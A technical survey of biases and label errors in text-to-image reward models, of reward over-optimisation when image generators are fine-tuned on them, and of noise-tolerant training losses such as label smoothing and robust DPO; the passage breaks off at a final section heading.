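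There is much less direct evidence on whether image raters favour the left or the right. The harm from such a preference depends mainly on how the images are placed. If a new generator's images always appear on the left, raters who tend to click left will inflate its win rate. Random order spreads this bias evenly over both generators, so it acts much like random error. It also makes the bias easy to measure, because without a side preference the left image should win about half of all comparisons. If it wins 53% of 10,000, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

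Raters may also favour images from a company they admire, which is a good reason to hide the generators' names, as Arena does. Hiding names works less well with regular users who can recognise a generator's style.

Many raters may miss the same detail in a long prompt. Gecko's raters disagreed more about long prompts, but disagreement can't reveal a detail that nearly all raters miss, because they then give the same answer. A developer can measure how often raters miss details by taking an image that matches a long prompt, changing one detail in the prompt's last sentence, and counting how many raters still answer "match". The natural remedy is a checklist, with its questions shuffled so that the same ones don't always come last, when raters are tired.

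### What reward models favour

Mannering and colleagues next tested whether reward models favour attractive faces too. They took 100 celebrity photographs and used an image editor to vary 40 attributes one at a time, such as hair colour or apparent age, which gave 16,000 images. They then correlated each reward model's score with the strength of each edit. For the "attractive" attribute, the correlation was 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3, 0.49 for MPS (another reward model trained on human preferences) and 0.30 for ImageReward. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation of the 40 attributes for every reward model except ImageReward. It was not among the top five for CLIP, which had no preference training.

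An edit that makes a face more attractive might also make the image cleaner, so the researchers tested HPSv3 on two sets of unedited photographs. The correlation between HPSv3's scores and attractiveness was 0.35 in both sets.

This bias can override the prompt. The HPSv2.1 score is supposed to measure, among other things, how well an image fits its prompt. In one test, a generator received the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", and a method called ReNO adjusted the generator's starting noise to raise this score. Average attractiveness, which a separate model predicted on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87.

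#### Perceived race, gender and sexualised images

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues used ReNO for a broader audit in *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), running it on three fast generators with several reward models. As a control, they used a score that rewards fine detail and involves no training data, which shows how much images drift under optimisation of any kind.

In the first experiment, the prompts specified a person's race and gender, as in "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone". An automatic classifier checked the images for sexual content. Optimising for PickScore raised the share of flagged images by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Exposed skin also increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

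In the second, the prompts gave only an occupation, such as "a photo of a doctor". The researchers chose starting noise that produced a person of a particular race and gender, optimised the image, and checked whether the person's perceived race or gender had changed. The table shows the results for race. The first column averages the figures for images that initially showed Asian, Black and Latino people.

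| Score that ReNO maximised | Non-White images that became White | Black images that became White | White images that stayed White |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 89% | 86% | 99% |
| ImageReward | 76% | 81% | 97% |
| CLIP | 36% | 33% | 87% |
| PickScore | 21% | 8% | 78% |
| Aesthetics predictor | 20% | 6% | 64% |
| Fine detail (control) | 20% | 10% | 90% |

PickScore, which did worst on sexualised images, barely differed from the control here. ImageReward also changed more than 39% of the women into men, and CLIP changed more than 26%.

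A program made these classifications by using CLIP to compare each image with photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender. Several of the reward models are also built on CLIP, so optimisation could have shifted some classifications more than a human viewer would notice. This effect is unlikely to explain the gap between HPS and PickScore, since both are built on CLIP.

Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored existing sets of images that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest on average, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". For occupations, the reward models tended to give higher scores to images showing the gender that is more common in that job. These scores partly measure how typical an image is. The prompt "a doctor" doesn't specify a gender, so an alignment reward should not favor either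 one.

#### Detail, brightness and colour

Some reward models may penalise an image for showing more than the prompt mentions. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, explain this with a rough model of CLIP's score:

score ≈ (information shared by image and prompt) / √(information in prompt × information in image)

Suppose a picture shows three red apples on a blue plate, and a second version adds a carved table, a window and a garden. If the additions double the information in the image but the information it shares with the text stays the same, the score falls by 29%, even though the apples are still correct.

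To test this, the team used language models to add detail to 360,000 short prompts from Pick-a-Pic, and generated a detailed image from each with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. They then measured how often each reward model scored the detailed image above the image a Pick-a-Pic user had originally preferred. CLIP did so 52.8% of the time, ImageReward 58.0%, HPSv2 71.6% and PickScore 75.4%.

Ba and colleagues count every other result as an error, but they assumed the detailed image was better without asking raters. If both images matched the prompt equally well, a figure near 50% would be correct for a score that measures only alignment. The detailed images also came from a newer generator than many of the originals.

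A comparison within one generator avoids that last problem. When Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo was given enriched prompts instead of short ones, its average CLIP score fell from 0.340 to 0.326 and its average ImageReward score from 0.955 to 0.914. Its average PickScore fell only from 22.03 to 22.01, whereas fine-tuning the same generator on PickScore raised it by 0.69. The penalty for detail seems real for CLIP but very small for PickScore.

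*AutoRubric-T2I* makes a related criticism, that reward models put too much weight on brightness, contrast, saturation and the presence of people. In its main example, the prompt asks for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. A generator fine-tuned on HPSv3 added a person nobody had requested, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score. The paper supports its criticism with images like this one and earlier work, but doesn't measure how brightness affects the score.

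In the accompanying benchmarks, fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 lowered its overall score on one test of prompt-following from 61.0% to 58.8%, but raised it on another from 65.3% to 68.8%. Fine-tuning with written criteria instead of HPSv3 raised both scores, to 62.7% and 71.6%.

Reward models differ in the look they favour. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), a study of filling in missing parts of images, found that HPSv2 favours bright light, rich detail and vivid colours, while PickScore favours dim light, simple compositions and muted colours. A later version, *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), reports measurements that support this and finds that combining several reward models gives images between the two extremes. Combining scores can cancel opposite biases, but it can't remove a bias that all the models share, such as a preference for attractive faces.

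#### People, language models and reward models

Parthasarathy and colleagues compared their raters' judgements with those of reward models and language models that take images as input. For overall quality, the correlation with the raters was 0.50 for PickScore, 0.46 for GPT-4o, 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 0.40 for both HPSv2 and ImageReward. These language models are now old, but the comparison shows that models with similar overall accuracy can give weight to different qualities. Unlike the raters' overall ratings, Claude's correlated closely with whether the requested objects were present.

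Each reward model gives only one score, so the researchers could not test the models on separate attributes. PickScore's lead therefore shows that it predicts what people like, but not whether its scores depend on which objects appear in an image or on how good the image looks.

Language models also share errors of their own. On a simple test of whether a computer-generated body was anatomically possible, a person scored 78%, while all five language models scored between 47% and 52%, about as well as guessing. The models often judged ordinary poses, such as running or kicking a ball, to be impossible.

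### Raters, images or the pretrained model?

A reward model can learn this bias from raters, but it can also acquire it in at least two other ways.

The choice of prompts and images can teach a reward model to favor attractive images even if every rater is perfect. Newer generators tend to make images that are both prettier and more accurate. If the prettier image is also the one with the right number of apples in 90% of the training pairs, a reward model that scores only beauty will predict 90% of the labels correctly. The remedy is to add pairs in which the plainer image is correct, because better raters would give the same labels.

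A reward model can also inherit bias from its pretrained model. CLIP, for example, learns from captioned images before it is fine-tuned on human ratings. If most photographs captioned "doctor" showed men, CLIP may already associate doctors with men, and fine-tuning on preferences may not remove that association.

Most of the studies compare models that differ in several of these respects at once.

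| Study | Most useful comparison | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| Mannering and colleagues | Preference-trained rewards with CLIP | Raters' tastes from the images and prompts they saw |
| Abdel Magid and colleagues | Reward models with CLIP and an untrained score | Raters from images and prompts |
| Ba and colleagues | CLIP with rewards built on it | Dislike of detail from correct penalties for unrequested content |
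| *Follow-Your-Preference* | Two rewards built on CLIP | Raters from images and prompts |
| *AutoRubric-T2I* | HPSv3 with criteria learned from some of the same preferences | The amount of data, the judging model and the form of the score |
| Parthasarathy and colleagues | People with language models on the same attributes | The reasons behind a reward model's single score |

The pretrained model contributes to the bias. In the race experiment, CLIP alone turned 36% of non-White images White, compared with 20% for the control. HPS and PickScore both started from CLIP, but HPS ended at 89% and PickScore at 21%, so something in their preference data or training must have strengthened the bias in HPS and weakened it in PickScore. For detail, preference training seems to have reduced a fault that was already in CLIP.

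ImageReward's weaker preference for attractive faces is harder to explain. Mannering and colleagues suggest that the instructions to its raters may be responsible, since they emphasised alignment and fidelity over personal taste. That fits their experiment with the two wordings. But ImageReward also differs from the other reward models in its raters, images and prompts, and it is built on the pretrained network BLIP rather than CLIP.

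In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) come closest to a proper test because they follow one bias through each stage. They first searched two preference datasets for pairs in which one image showed a man and the other a woman doing the same activity, such as cooking or reading. Raters in HPDv2 chose the man more often for 18 of 26 activities, while users in Pick-a-Pic chose the woman more often for 11 of 18.

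These differences are weak evidence of rater bias. If each activity were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about 48% of the time. Raters may also have chosen the man because the generator drew him better, which would be a bias in the images.

The researchers then scored new images of men and women with prompts that did not mention gender. CLIP scored women higher by 0.07 standard deviations, and PickScore scored them higher by 0.12. HPSv2.0, which starts from CLIP and trains on HPDv2, scored men higher by 0.60. This large change from CLIP must come from preference training, but this test alone doesn't show whether the raters or the images caused it.

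In the last step, Cai and colleagues isolated the effect of the labels. They built two training sets from the same 2.94 million pairs of a man and a woman, labelling the man as the winner in every pair of one set and the woman in every pair of the other. They added the same ordinary preference pairs to both sets and trained a reward model on each. One model favoured men by 1.53 standard deviations and the other favoured women by 0.74. The images, prompts and pretrained model were the same, so the labels must have caused the difference.

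This shows that biased labels are enough to produce a biased reward. Real raters' labels may not be biased enough to explain the bias in HPSv2.0, because no group of raters would choose the man every time. Labels favoring men moved the reward 1.60 towards men from CLIP's starting point, while labels favoring women moved it only 0.67 towards women. This difference suggests that the images, the added pairs or the pretrained model also influenced the reward.

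The results for race are less consistent. In this study, HPSv2.0 scored White people slightly below average, whereas HPS strongly favoured them in the audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues. The two studies used different images, prompts and methods, so a bias measured on one set of images may not appear in another.

A more realistic version of the relabelling experiment would keep the images, prompts and pretrained model fixed and change only the question raters answer. One group would choose the image they liked better, and another would count the objects and then judge how well each image matches the prompt. Any consistent difference between the two reward models would come from the raters' answers.

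A developer can run a smaller check without training anything new. The developer needs a few hundred pairs in which the prettier image has the wrong number of objects, as many pairs in which the prettier image has the right number, and the correct count for every image. The developer then compares the choices of the raters, the original pretrained model and the finished reward model. If the raters mostly choose by beauty, the question they are asked needs changing. If the raters count correctly but both models prefer the prettier image, training has failed to correct an existing bias. If only the finished reward model makes this error, the most likely cause is a training set in which the prettier image was nearly always the correct one.

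## Fine-tuning an image generator on an imperfect reward

A reward model that overrates one image in a hundred can do very well on an accuracy test and still be a poor training target, because the overrated images are the ones that rank highest when a developer selects or trains for high scores. How much harm this does depends on the kind of error.

### Picking the best of several images

Best-of-n selection is the simplest case. If the quality of a generator's images for one prompt follows a normal distribution and the score measures quality perfectly, the highest-scoring of 16 images is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean quality.

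Now add an error to each score that is also normally distributed, has nothing to do with quality, and varies as much as quality does. The winner's score is then 2.50 above average, but half of that is luck, and its quality is only 1.25 above average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. With score and quality both measured from their averages, and V standing for variance,

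expected quality = score × V_quality / (V_quality + V_error)

The fraction is always positive, so a higher score means higher expected quality however large the error is. If V_error were nine times V_quality, the best of 16 images would still gain 0.56. Errors like these reduce the gain but don't make the images worse. But even with equal variances, a developer would need nearly 100 images to get the gain of 1.77 that a perfect score would give with 16.

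Quality can fall if the errors are concentrated in bad images. Suppose the score is perfect except for one image in 100, which gets the top score because of some garish feature, although its quality is one standard deviation below average. The table shows the average quality of the selected image.

| Images to choose from | Perfect score | Error varies as much as quality | Perfect except for 1 bad image in 100 |
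|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.36 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.66 | 0.76 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 2.00 | −0.71 |

With 16 images, there is a 15% chance that at least one is garish. With 256, the chance is 92%, and the selected image is on average worse than one picked at random. Yet on ordinary pairs, the score in the last column picks the better image about 98% of the time, compared with 75% for the score in the column before it. Someone choosing between the two rewards by testing them on ordinary pairs would therefore pick the one that fails when selecting from many images.

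### Why quality falls

Gao and colleagues measured this kind of decline in language models. Because human judgements are expensive, they instead used a large reward model to label up to 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. As they optimised against a smaller model, the score it gave kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

The labels in this experiment contained no errors, because the answer that the large model scored higher always won. Over-optimisation therefore doesn't require label errors. Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to outputs unlike any in the training data. If longer answers were always better in training, for example, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping. An image reward could do the same with brightness. Brighter apple pictures may have won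 most of the training comparisons, but none was as bright as the generator's pictures after a thousand steps of training.

Their results fit two simple formulas. If d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model, the true score changes by

d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n selection

d × (α − β × log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α describes the early gain and β describes the later decline. Independent errors like those in the first calculation lower α. The researchers attribute β mainly to unfamiliar outputs, and β was smaller for larger reward models. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly did better than guessing.

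Rare but enormous errors could also cause a decline. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study training with a penalty for moving away from the original model. They prove that if large errors are rare enough, loosening the penalty lets true quality keep rising. If large errors are more common (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), some models can reach an arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the original. Large errors seemed to be rare enough in the reward models they measured, so unfamiliar outputs are the more likely explanation for most declines.

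How far a developer can usefully optimise also depends on the number of ratings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives a limit on the gain that grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the divergence from the original model. Its language-model experiments, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, fit the predicted dependence on M closely. In best-of-n selection K is about log n − 1, so ten times as many ratings justify choosing among at most about ten times as many candidates.

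DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula above also fits language models trained with DPO and similar methods. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) suggest a further cause for image generators in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*. DPO lowers its loss partly by making the generator worse at reproducing the rejected image. There are many ways to move away from a bad picture of two apples, and some lead to pictures unlike anything in the original training data. In a toy example, tying the generator more closely to the preferred examples raised a combined score for preference and realism from 0.63 to 0.90. The paper's proof covers only updates that point away from realistic images, and it doesn't establish how often updates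 in real training do this.

### Flipping labels on purpose

Random label errors should reduce the gain without reversing it, like the independent errors in the first calculation. In *When Preferences Diverge*, Zhang and colleagues tested this on about 959,000 Pick-a-Pic comparisons. They flipped a random share of the labels, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL with ordinary DPO, and scored the new images with ImageReward. The table adds the share of the original improvement that remained.

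| Labels flipped | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Gain kept | SDXL | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | −0.15 | – | 0.51 | – |
| 0% | 0.16 | 100% | 0.87 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 65% | 0.79 | 78% |
| 20% | 0.00 | 48% | 0.70 | 53% |
| 30% | −0.05 | 32% | 0.66 | 42% |

Fine-tuning improved both generators even with 30% of the labels flipped. Zhang and colleagues describe the outcome as a total deterioration, citing the negative score at 30%, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 started even lower, at −0.15.

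The losses are roughly consistent with flips at rate ε shrinking small score gaps to 1 − 2ε of their size, which would leave 80%, 60% and 40% of the gain. SDXL comes close to these figures, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 loses somewhat more. Three other automatic scores give similar results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 70 to 73% of the gain left at the lowest flip rate, 53 to 54% at the middle one and 29 to 33% at the highest. Some of the gain may be lost because the generator changes less, in which case a smaller β in the DPO loss could recover part of it.

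The experiment has three limits. The flips were random, whereas real mistakes cluster on difficult or misleading pairs, as the researchers acknowledge.

Pick-a-Pic's original labels also contained errors. If 20% of them were wrong, flipping a random 20% of all labels would raise the error rate to 32%, because some flips would correct an error. The percentages in the table would still roughly indicate the relative loss, but the 0% row would understate what clean labels could achieve.

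Finally, the evaluation used only learned scores, with no human comparisons of the images. One of the scores, PickScore, was trained on Pick-a-Pic users' choices and may have the same faults as that data. Scores for general appeal would also barely change if the generator had become worse at drawing the requested number of apples.

### What poorly aligned rewards do

A random-number generator can't add realistic, clustered errors to a dataset. Kim and colleagues instead compared existing reward models of different quality. Their benchmark, TIA2, has 27,500 images, 50 for each of 550 prompts. The prompts are the 150 counting prompts mentioned near the start, 300 that name two objects, such as "a cat and a dog", and 100 from existing collections. Three raters marked each image as good, bad or too hard to answer, and about 42% of the images got at least two "good" marks.

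The next table shows how often each model scores a matching image above a non-matching one for the same prompt. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Model | Existing prompts | Counting | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| ImageReward | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| PickScore | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

ImageReward and PickScore, which were trained on human preferences, did better than the two general-purpose models, but all four were weak at counting. Kim and colleagues then used each model to pick the best of 16, 64 and 256 images. In their published examples, the images BLIP-2 picked got worse as the number of candidates grew, as in the last column of the first table. ImageReward sometimes picked images with an object only partly visible. After fine-tuning on these rewards, generators left out objects, added unrequested ones, or drew the wrong number.

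The human evaluation was small, with three people judging 60 sets of images. It compared generators fine-tuned on a corrected reward, which the next section describes, with generators fine-tuned on ImageReward or PickScore. With supervised fine-tuning, the corrected reward won about twice as often on alignment, and image quality was similar. With reinforcement learning, its lead on alignment was larger, but the images looked worse. Kim and colleagues suspect this is because the TIA2 raters, whose labels they used to tune the correction, had mainly judged alignment.

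This evidence makes it plausible that poorly aligned rewards lead to more over-optimisation. But the decline in quality appears mostly in selected examples, and human raters judged images from only one stopping point, not throughout training. The prompts also came from the benchmark used to tune the correction, which gave the correction an advantage.

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tracked several measures throughout training. They fine-tuned Janus-Pro, an open image generator, separately on HPS, on an object detector and on a language model that judges whether an image matches its prompt. Each reward mainly improved its own kind of score. Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures with less accurate objects, and most measures collapsed after about 1,200 steps. Training on the detector produced simple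 scenes with clearly visible objects but less realism. Training on both together was steadier, but the colours were still oversaturated.

Every reward also led to duplicated limbs, distorted objects and similar faults. To find out why, the researchers tested the rewards on 202 pairs in which only one image had such a fault. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, and ImageReward did so in 68%, counting ties as half. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. Optimising these scores therefore does little to prevent such faults.

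All the fine-tuned generators still scored higher than the original on consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics, the three qualities measured by the WISE benchmark. Hong and colleagues then built a fault detector from about 200 example images and added it to the HPS reward. Realism rose from 0.45 to 0.58, while aesthetics fell from 0.61 to 0.55.

### The Arena study

If over-optimisation came mainly from too few votes or careless ones, a very large, cleaned dataset should largely prevent it. The best test of this so far is an October 2026 study by Ban and colleagues, who trained a preference reward on about 5 million filtered Arena votes on images from more than 100 generators. They used it to fine-tune FLUX.2-dev, a large open generator, and compared five checkpoints with the original on 1,000 prompts. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a language model that accepts images, judged each pair in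 both orders.

The reward kept rising during training, but the images didn't keep improving. With the Arena reward, the fine-tuned generator's win rate against the original peaked at 50.7%, which is no real improvement, and then fell. With PickScore as the reward, the best win rate was 46.1%. On faithfulness to the prompt, both versions had win rates that were below 50% and falling, but the Arena version stayed roughly even with the original on aesthetics.

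A second judge, GPT-5.4, gave the Arena version 41.7% and the PickScore version 51.7%, so it is unclear which reward did worse on FLUX.2-dev. The result is much clearer for another generator, Ideogram 4, where training on preferences alone produced win rates of only 27% and 33% with Gemini as the judge.

Ban and colleagues explain that a single score lets gains in one quality make up for losses in another. In the previous section's example, pretty light was worth 1.47 points and the right number of apples 0.62. If light is also easier to improve, a generator can raise its reward by improving the light even while leaving out an apple.

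They therefore added two checklists, or rubrics. For the first, a language model wrote about 182,000 questions for 10,000 training prompts, roughly 18 per prompt, and another model answered them for each image. If an object was missing, all questions about its colour or position counted as failed. The second checklist penalised things the prompt didn't ask for. It applied only to the 31% of prompts that seemed to call for strict adherence, since a prompt like "cat in red moccasins" leaves room for invention. They put all the scores on a common scale and weighted them equally.

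| Reward for FLUX.2-dev | Best win rate against the original |
|---|---|
| Checklist of requested content only | 36.6% |
| Votes only | 50.7% |
| Votes and checklist of requested content | 58.9% |
| Both, plus a check for unrequested content on every prompt | 60.5% |
| Both, plus that check on strict prompts only | 64.2% |

The checklist did worst on its own. Generators trained on it produced images with less detail and left out requested styles and scenery, so a checklist is no safer than votes as the only training target.

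The best combination still had loopholes. In 205 losing images, the researchers found two recurring faults: garbled text that nobody had requested, and a photographic look where the prompt asked for something else, such as a storybook illustration. They added a detector for each fault and cancelled any above-average preference score for an image in which a detector found its fault. This gave a win rate of 63.5%, compared with 52.6% when they instead rewarded images for passing the detectors. Cancelling the score removes the benefit of a known fault without giving the generator another score to exploit. The method didn't improve on the 64.2% in the table by itself, but averaging the weights of the generators trained with and without it gave 66.0%.

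People then compared this averaged generator with others in blind votes on Arena. Its rating was 1,202, compared with 1,133 for the original FLUX.2-dev. This 69-point lead corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons and is well outside the margins of error of 13 and 14 points. Ideogram 4 gained only about 20 points.

These votes show that the complete method works, but not how much each part contributed, because the test didn't include a generator trained on votes alone. They also can't reveal faults that Arena's voters overlook, since the test and the preference reward rely on the same kind of vote.

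### Label errors or missing coverage?

Random label errors seem to explain little of the decline. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, quality fell even though every label was correct. Zhang and colleagues still saw an improvement after flipping 30% of the labels. Hong and colleagues' object detector was trained without preference votes, but a generator trained on it developed the same structural faults.

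The Arena results allow a rough comparison of sizes. With all the votes, adding the checklists raised the win rate by 13.5 points, from 50.7% to 64.2%. The researchers also varied the number of votes while keeping the checklists:

| Votes used to train the preference reward | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53.7% |
| 100,000 | 60.7% |
| 500,000 | 61.1% |
| 5.6 million | 64.2% |

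More votes clearly helped, but most of the gain came from the first 100,000. If a fifth of the votes were randomly flipped, removing those errors would help about as much as collecting 2.8 times as many votes. At the rate of improvement between the last two rows, that would add a little over one point to the win rate. This estimate is rough because each win rate comes from a single training run, has a margin of error of about 2.5 points and depends on an AI judge. Even so, the effect of random errors would have to be several times larger than this estimate to match that of the missing checks.

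The 13.5 points are harder to divide among causes, because the votes could underweight the number of apples for three reasons. Voters may not notice that an apple is missing, which is a label error they share. They may notice but prefer the prettier picture anyway, which is a correct answer to a question about preference. Or the dataset may contain too few pairs that differ in number for a reward model to learn how much the number matters. Checklists help in all three cases, so their success doesn't show which is most common.

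Li and colleagues' work on coloured shapes provides some evidence that coverage matters by itself. They used their exact, program-checked scores as a reward for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and its accuracy on such scenes rose from 2.8% to 28.3%. Counting and positioning also improved on ordinary prompts. When they mixed this reward with existing ones, including PickScore, people preferred the results. The new reward added a signal that the others lacked, without any correction of human ratings.

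Showing voters the disputed detail, as described earlier for raters who disagree, could distinguish between the first two explanations. A few hundred comparisons in which the winning image lacks a requested object would be enough. If most voters change their vote, a clearer interface or a checklist would help. If most don't, the developer needs to ask about alignment separately.

### Warning signs during fine-tuning

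The reward itself can't reveal over-optimisation, because it rises either way. A developer has to watch other things.

| Warning sign | How to check for it |
|---|---|
| People stop preferring newer checkpoints while the reward still rises | Have people compare several checkpoints with the original generator |
| Alignment falls while the images look better | Ask about alignment and appearance separately, with a checklist for countable details |
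| Other scores stall or fall | Use scores with different training data and different purposes |
| Colours become more saturated, or every style turns photographic | Compare images from the new and original generators for the same prompt |
| Duplicated objects, distorted limbs or unrequested text become common | Inspect a random sample and the highest-scoring images |
| Images for one prompt become nearly identical | Generate several images per prompt and measure how much they vary |
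| Scores rise above those of almost all rated images | Compare them with the scores of images in the training data |

The gap between the reward and human judgement can grow while quality is still improving. In the first calculation, with equal variances, increasing the number of candidates from 16 to 256 raises the winning image's score from 2.50 to 4.00 and its quality from 1.25 to 2.00. The time to stop is when quality levels off or falls.

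A second reward model is a useful check only if its faults differ from those of the first. When Hong and colleagues trained on HPS, a separate aesthetics score also rose, even as the objects became less accurate. A developer watching only those two scores would have seen steady progress. An object detector or a checklist would have been a much better second measure.

Human comparisons are affordable at this stage. About 400 independent comparisons per checkpoint are enough to measure a win rate to within 5 percentage points, so five checkpoints take 2,000. Including prompts with numbers, positions and written text helps reveal declines that an average over easy prompts can hide. Images that the reward overrates collect among the highest-scoring ones, so these are worth checking separately, but they shouldn't count towards the win rate.

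A stronger penalty for moving away from the original generator may not solve the problem. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had much the same effect as stopping earlier, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. If quality has started to fall, the simplest response is to return to the last good checkpoint. To improve the generator further, the developer can collect new ratings of that checkpoint's images and retrain the reward model on them, including the oversaturated or duplicated apples it had been overrating. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing the same total distance d into k such rounds would add β × d × log k to the final quality, if α and β stay the same in every round. New ratings therefore help most when β is large, meaning that quality declines steeply, but only if the raters notice the flaws in the images.

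## Training methods that tolerate label errors

Collecting new ratings costs money, and the new ratings contain errors too. Some training methods instead try to limit the damage from wrong labels already in a dataset. Each method assumes something about which labels are likely to be wrong, and some do harm when that assumption fails.

### Label smoothing and robust DPO

Label smoothing assumes that a share ε of the labels is wrong, with no way to know which ones. Let ℓ(w, l) be the ordinary loss for a pair with recorded winner w and loser l, and ℓ(l, w) the loss with the two swapped. The smoothed loss is

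(1 − ε) × ℓ(w, l) + ε × ℓ(l, w)

This is equivalent to giving every pair a soft label of 1 − ε. When ε is 20%, the loss on a single pair is smallest when the preferred item's reward is 1.39 higher than the other's, whereas the ordinary loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Memorising individual labels therefore lowers the loss by less.

Flipped labels shrink the learned reward gap between two images, and label smoothing shrinks it further. With a true gap of 2 and 20% of labels flipped, ordinary training fits a gap of 0.99 and smoothing reduces it to 0.56, though the better image still gets the higher reward.

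Robust DPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues developed for language models, corrects for the shrinkage instead. It subtracts the swapped loss and rescales the result:

[(1 − ε) × ℓ(w, l) − ε × ℓ(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose training has put the better image ahead by a margin of 1, and ε is 20%.

| | Label is right | Label is flipped | Average with 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.51 |
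| Robust DPO's loss | −0.02 | 1.65 | 0.31 |

The average corrected loss equals the ordinary loss on an error-free label at any margin. With enough data, training therefore pushes scores toward those that clean labels would have given.

The correction makes the loss more variable. The two possible losses now differ by 1.67 instead of 1, so their variance is 2.8 times as high. Flips increase the number of votes a developer needs by the same factor, 1/(1 − 2ε)². Robust DPO removes the systematic shrinkage but can't recover the information lost to flips.

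The negative value in the table also points to a risk, because the corrected loss on a single pair has no lower limit. With ε at 20%, it eventually falls by a third of a point for every extra point of margin. A model flexible enough to memorise each label can therefore lower its loss indefinitely by widening the gap between the two images' scores, even in pairs with flipped labels.

The developer also has to know ε. The next table shows the gap that robust DPO would fit if the true gap were 2 and the true flip rate were 20%.

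| Flip rate the developer assumes | Fitted gap |
|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary loss) | 0.99 |
| 10% | 1.30 |
| 20% | 2.00 |
| 25% | 3.10 |
| 30% | Grows without limit |

Few developers will know the label error rate, ε, precisely, and guessing too low is clearly safer than guessing too high. Estimates based on agreement between ImageReward's raters ranged from 18 to 28%, and they included some real differences of opinion as well as mistakes.

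Correcting for random label flips is harmful when raters share a bias. If 60% of labels favour the pretty picture with a missing apple, ordinary training gives it a reward 0.41 higher than the picture with the right count. Robust DPO with ε set to 20% widens the gap to 0.69, because it treats the correct minority labels as flips.

Zhang and colleagues tested robust DPO, but not label smoothing, on image generators. When they flipped 20% of Pick-a-Pic's labels, Stable Diffusion 1.5 averaged an ImageReward score of 0.03 with robust DPO and 0.00 with ordinary DPO. Ordinary DPO scored 0.16 without the added flips, so robust DPO recovered about a fifth of the loss. With the original labels, robust DPO scored higher than ordinary DPO on both Stable Diffusion 1.5 (0.20 versus 0.16) and the larger SDXL (0.93 versus 0.87).

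These gains are much smaller than the theory might suggest. One possible reason is that when the margin is near zero, the correction only makes every training step larger by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε). Common training algorithms normalise the size of their steps, which would cancel most of this increase.

### A score with a mean and a spread

A single flip rate does not account for some images being harder to judge than others. HPSv3, the reward model that Ma and colleagues trained on HPDv3, outputs a mean and a spread for each image, which define a normal distribution of possible scores. The chance that image A beats image B is the usual logistic function of the score difference, averaged over both distributions.

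Suppose A's mean is 2 higher than B's. With no spread, A should win 88% of the time. This falls to 82% if both images have a spread of 1, and to 73% if both have a spread of 2. If the recorded winner is B, the loss is 2.13 with no spread but only 1.30 with a spread of 2. Training can therefore reduce the loss from a surprising label by increasing the spread, without moving the means as far.

This method assumes that the model can recognise the images on which labels are unreliable. The spread depends only on the prompt and the image, so it can widen for a kind of image that often receives inconsistent labels, such as an abstract sculpture. But nothing in an ordinary dog picture shows that a rater clicked the wrong button. If such mistakes are equally common for all images, the model can only widen every spread, which mainly changes the scale of the scores. On the two-apple picture, a bias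 shared by nearly all raters would produce consistent labels, so the model would learn a narrow spread around the wrong score.

To test the loss, Ma and colleagues trained the same network on the same data with and without the spread. The table shows how often each version predicted people's recorded choices.

| Test set | Ordinary loss | Mean and spread |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 66.1% | 66.8% |
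| Pick-a-Pic | 70.6% | 72.8% |
| HPDv2 | 85.3% | 85.4% |
| HPDv3 | 76.3% | 76.9% |

Accuracy rose on all four, but three of the gains are below one percentage point, and the paper reports no repeated runs that would show how much of the improvement is due to chance. Network size had a much larger effect. With the new loss, a 7-billion-parameter network scored 76.9% on HPDv3, while a 2-billion-parameter network scored 66.3%.

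The model always predicts that the image with the higher mean will win, regardless of the spreads. Any gain in accuracy must therefore come from better means, which the spreads affect only during training. The test may also understate the method's value, because much of the training data consisted of pairs on which many raters had agreed. Filtering for agreement had already removed most label errors, so there were fewer left for an error-tolerant loss to handle.

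### Distrusting labels that the model contradicts

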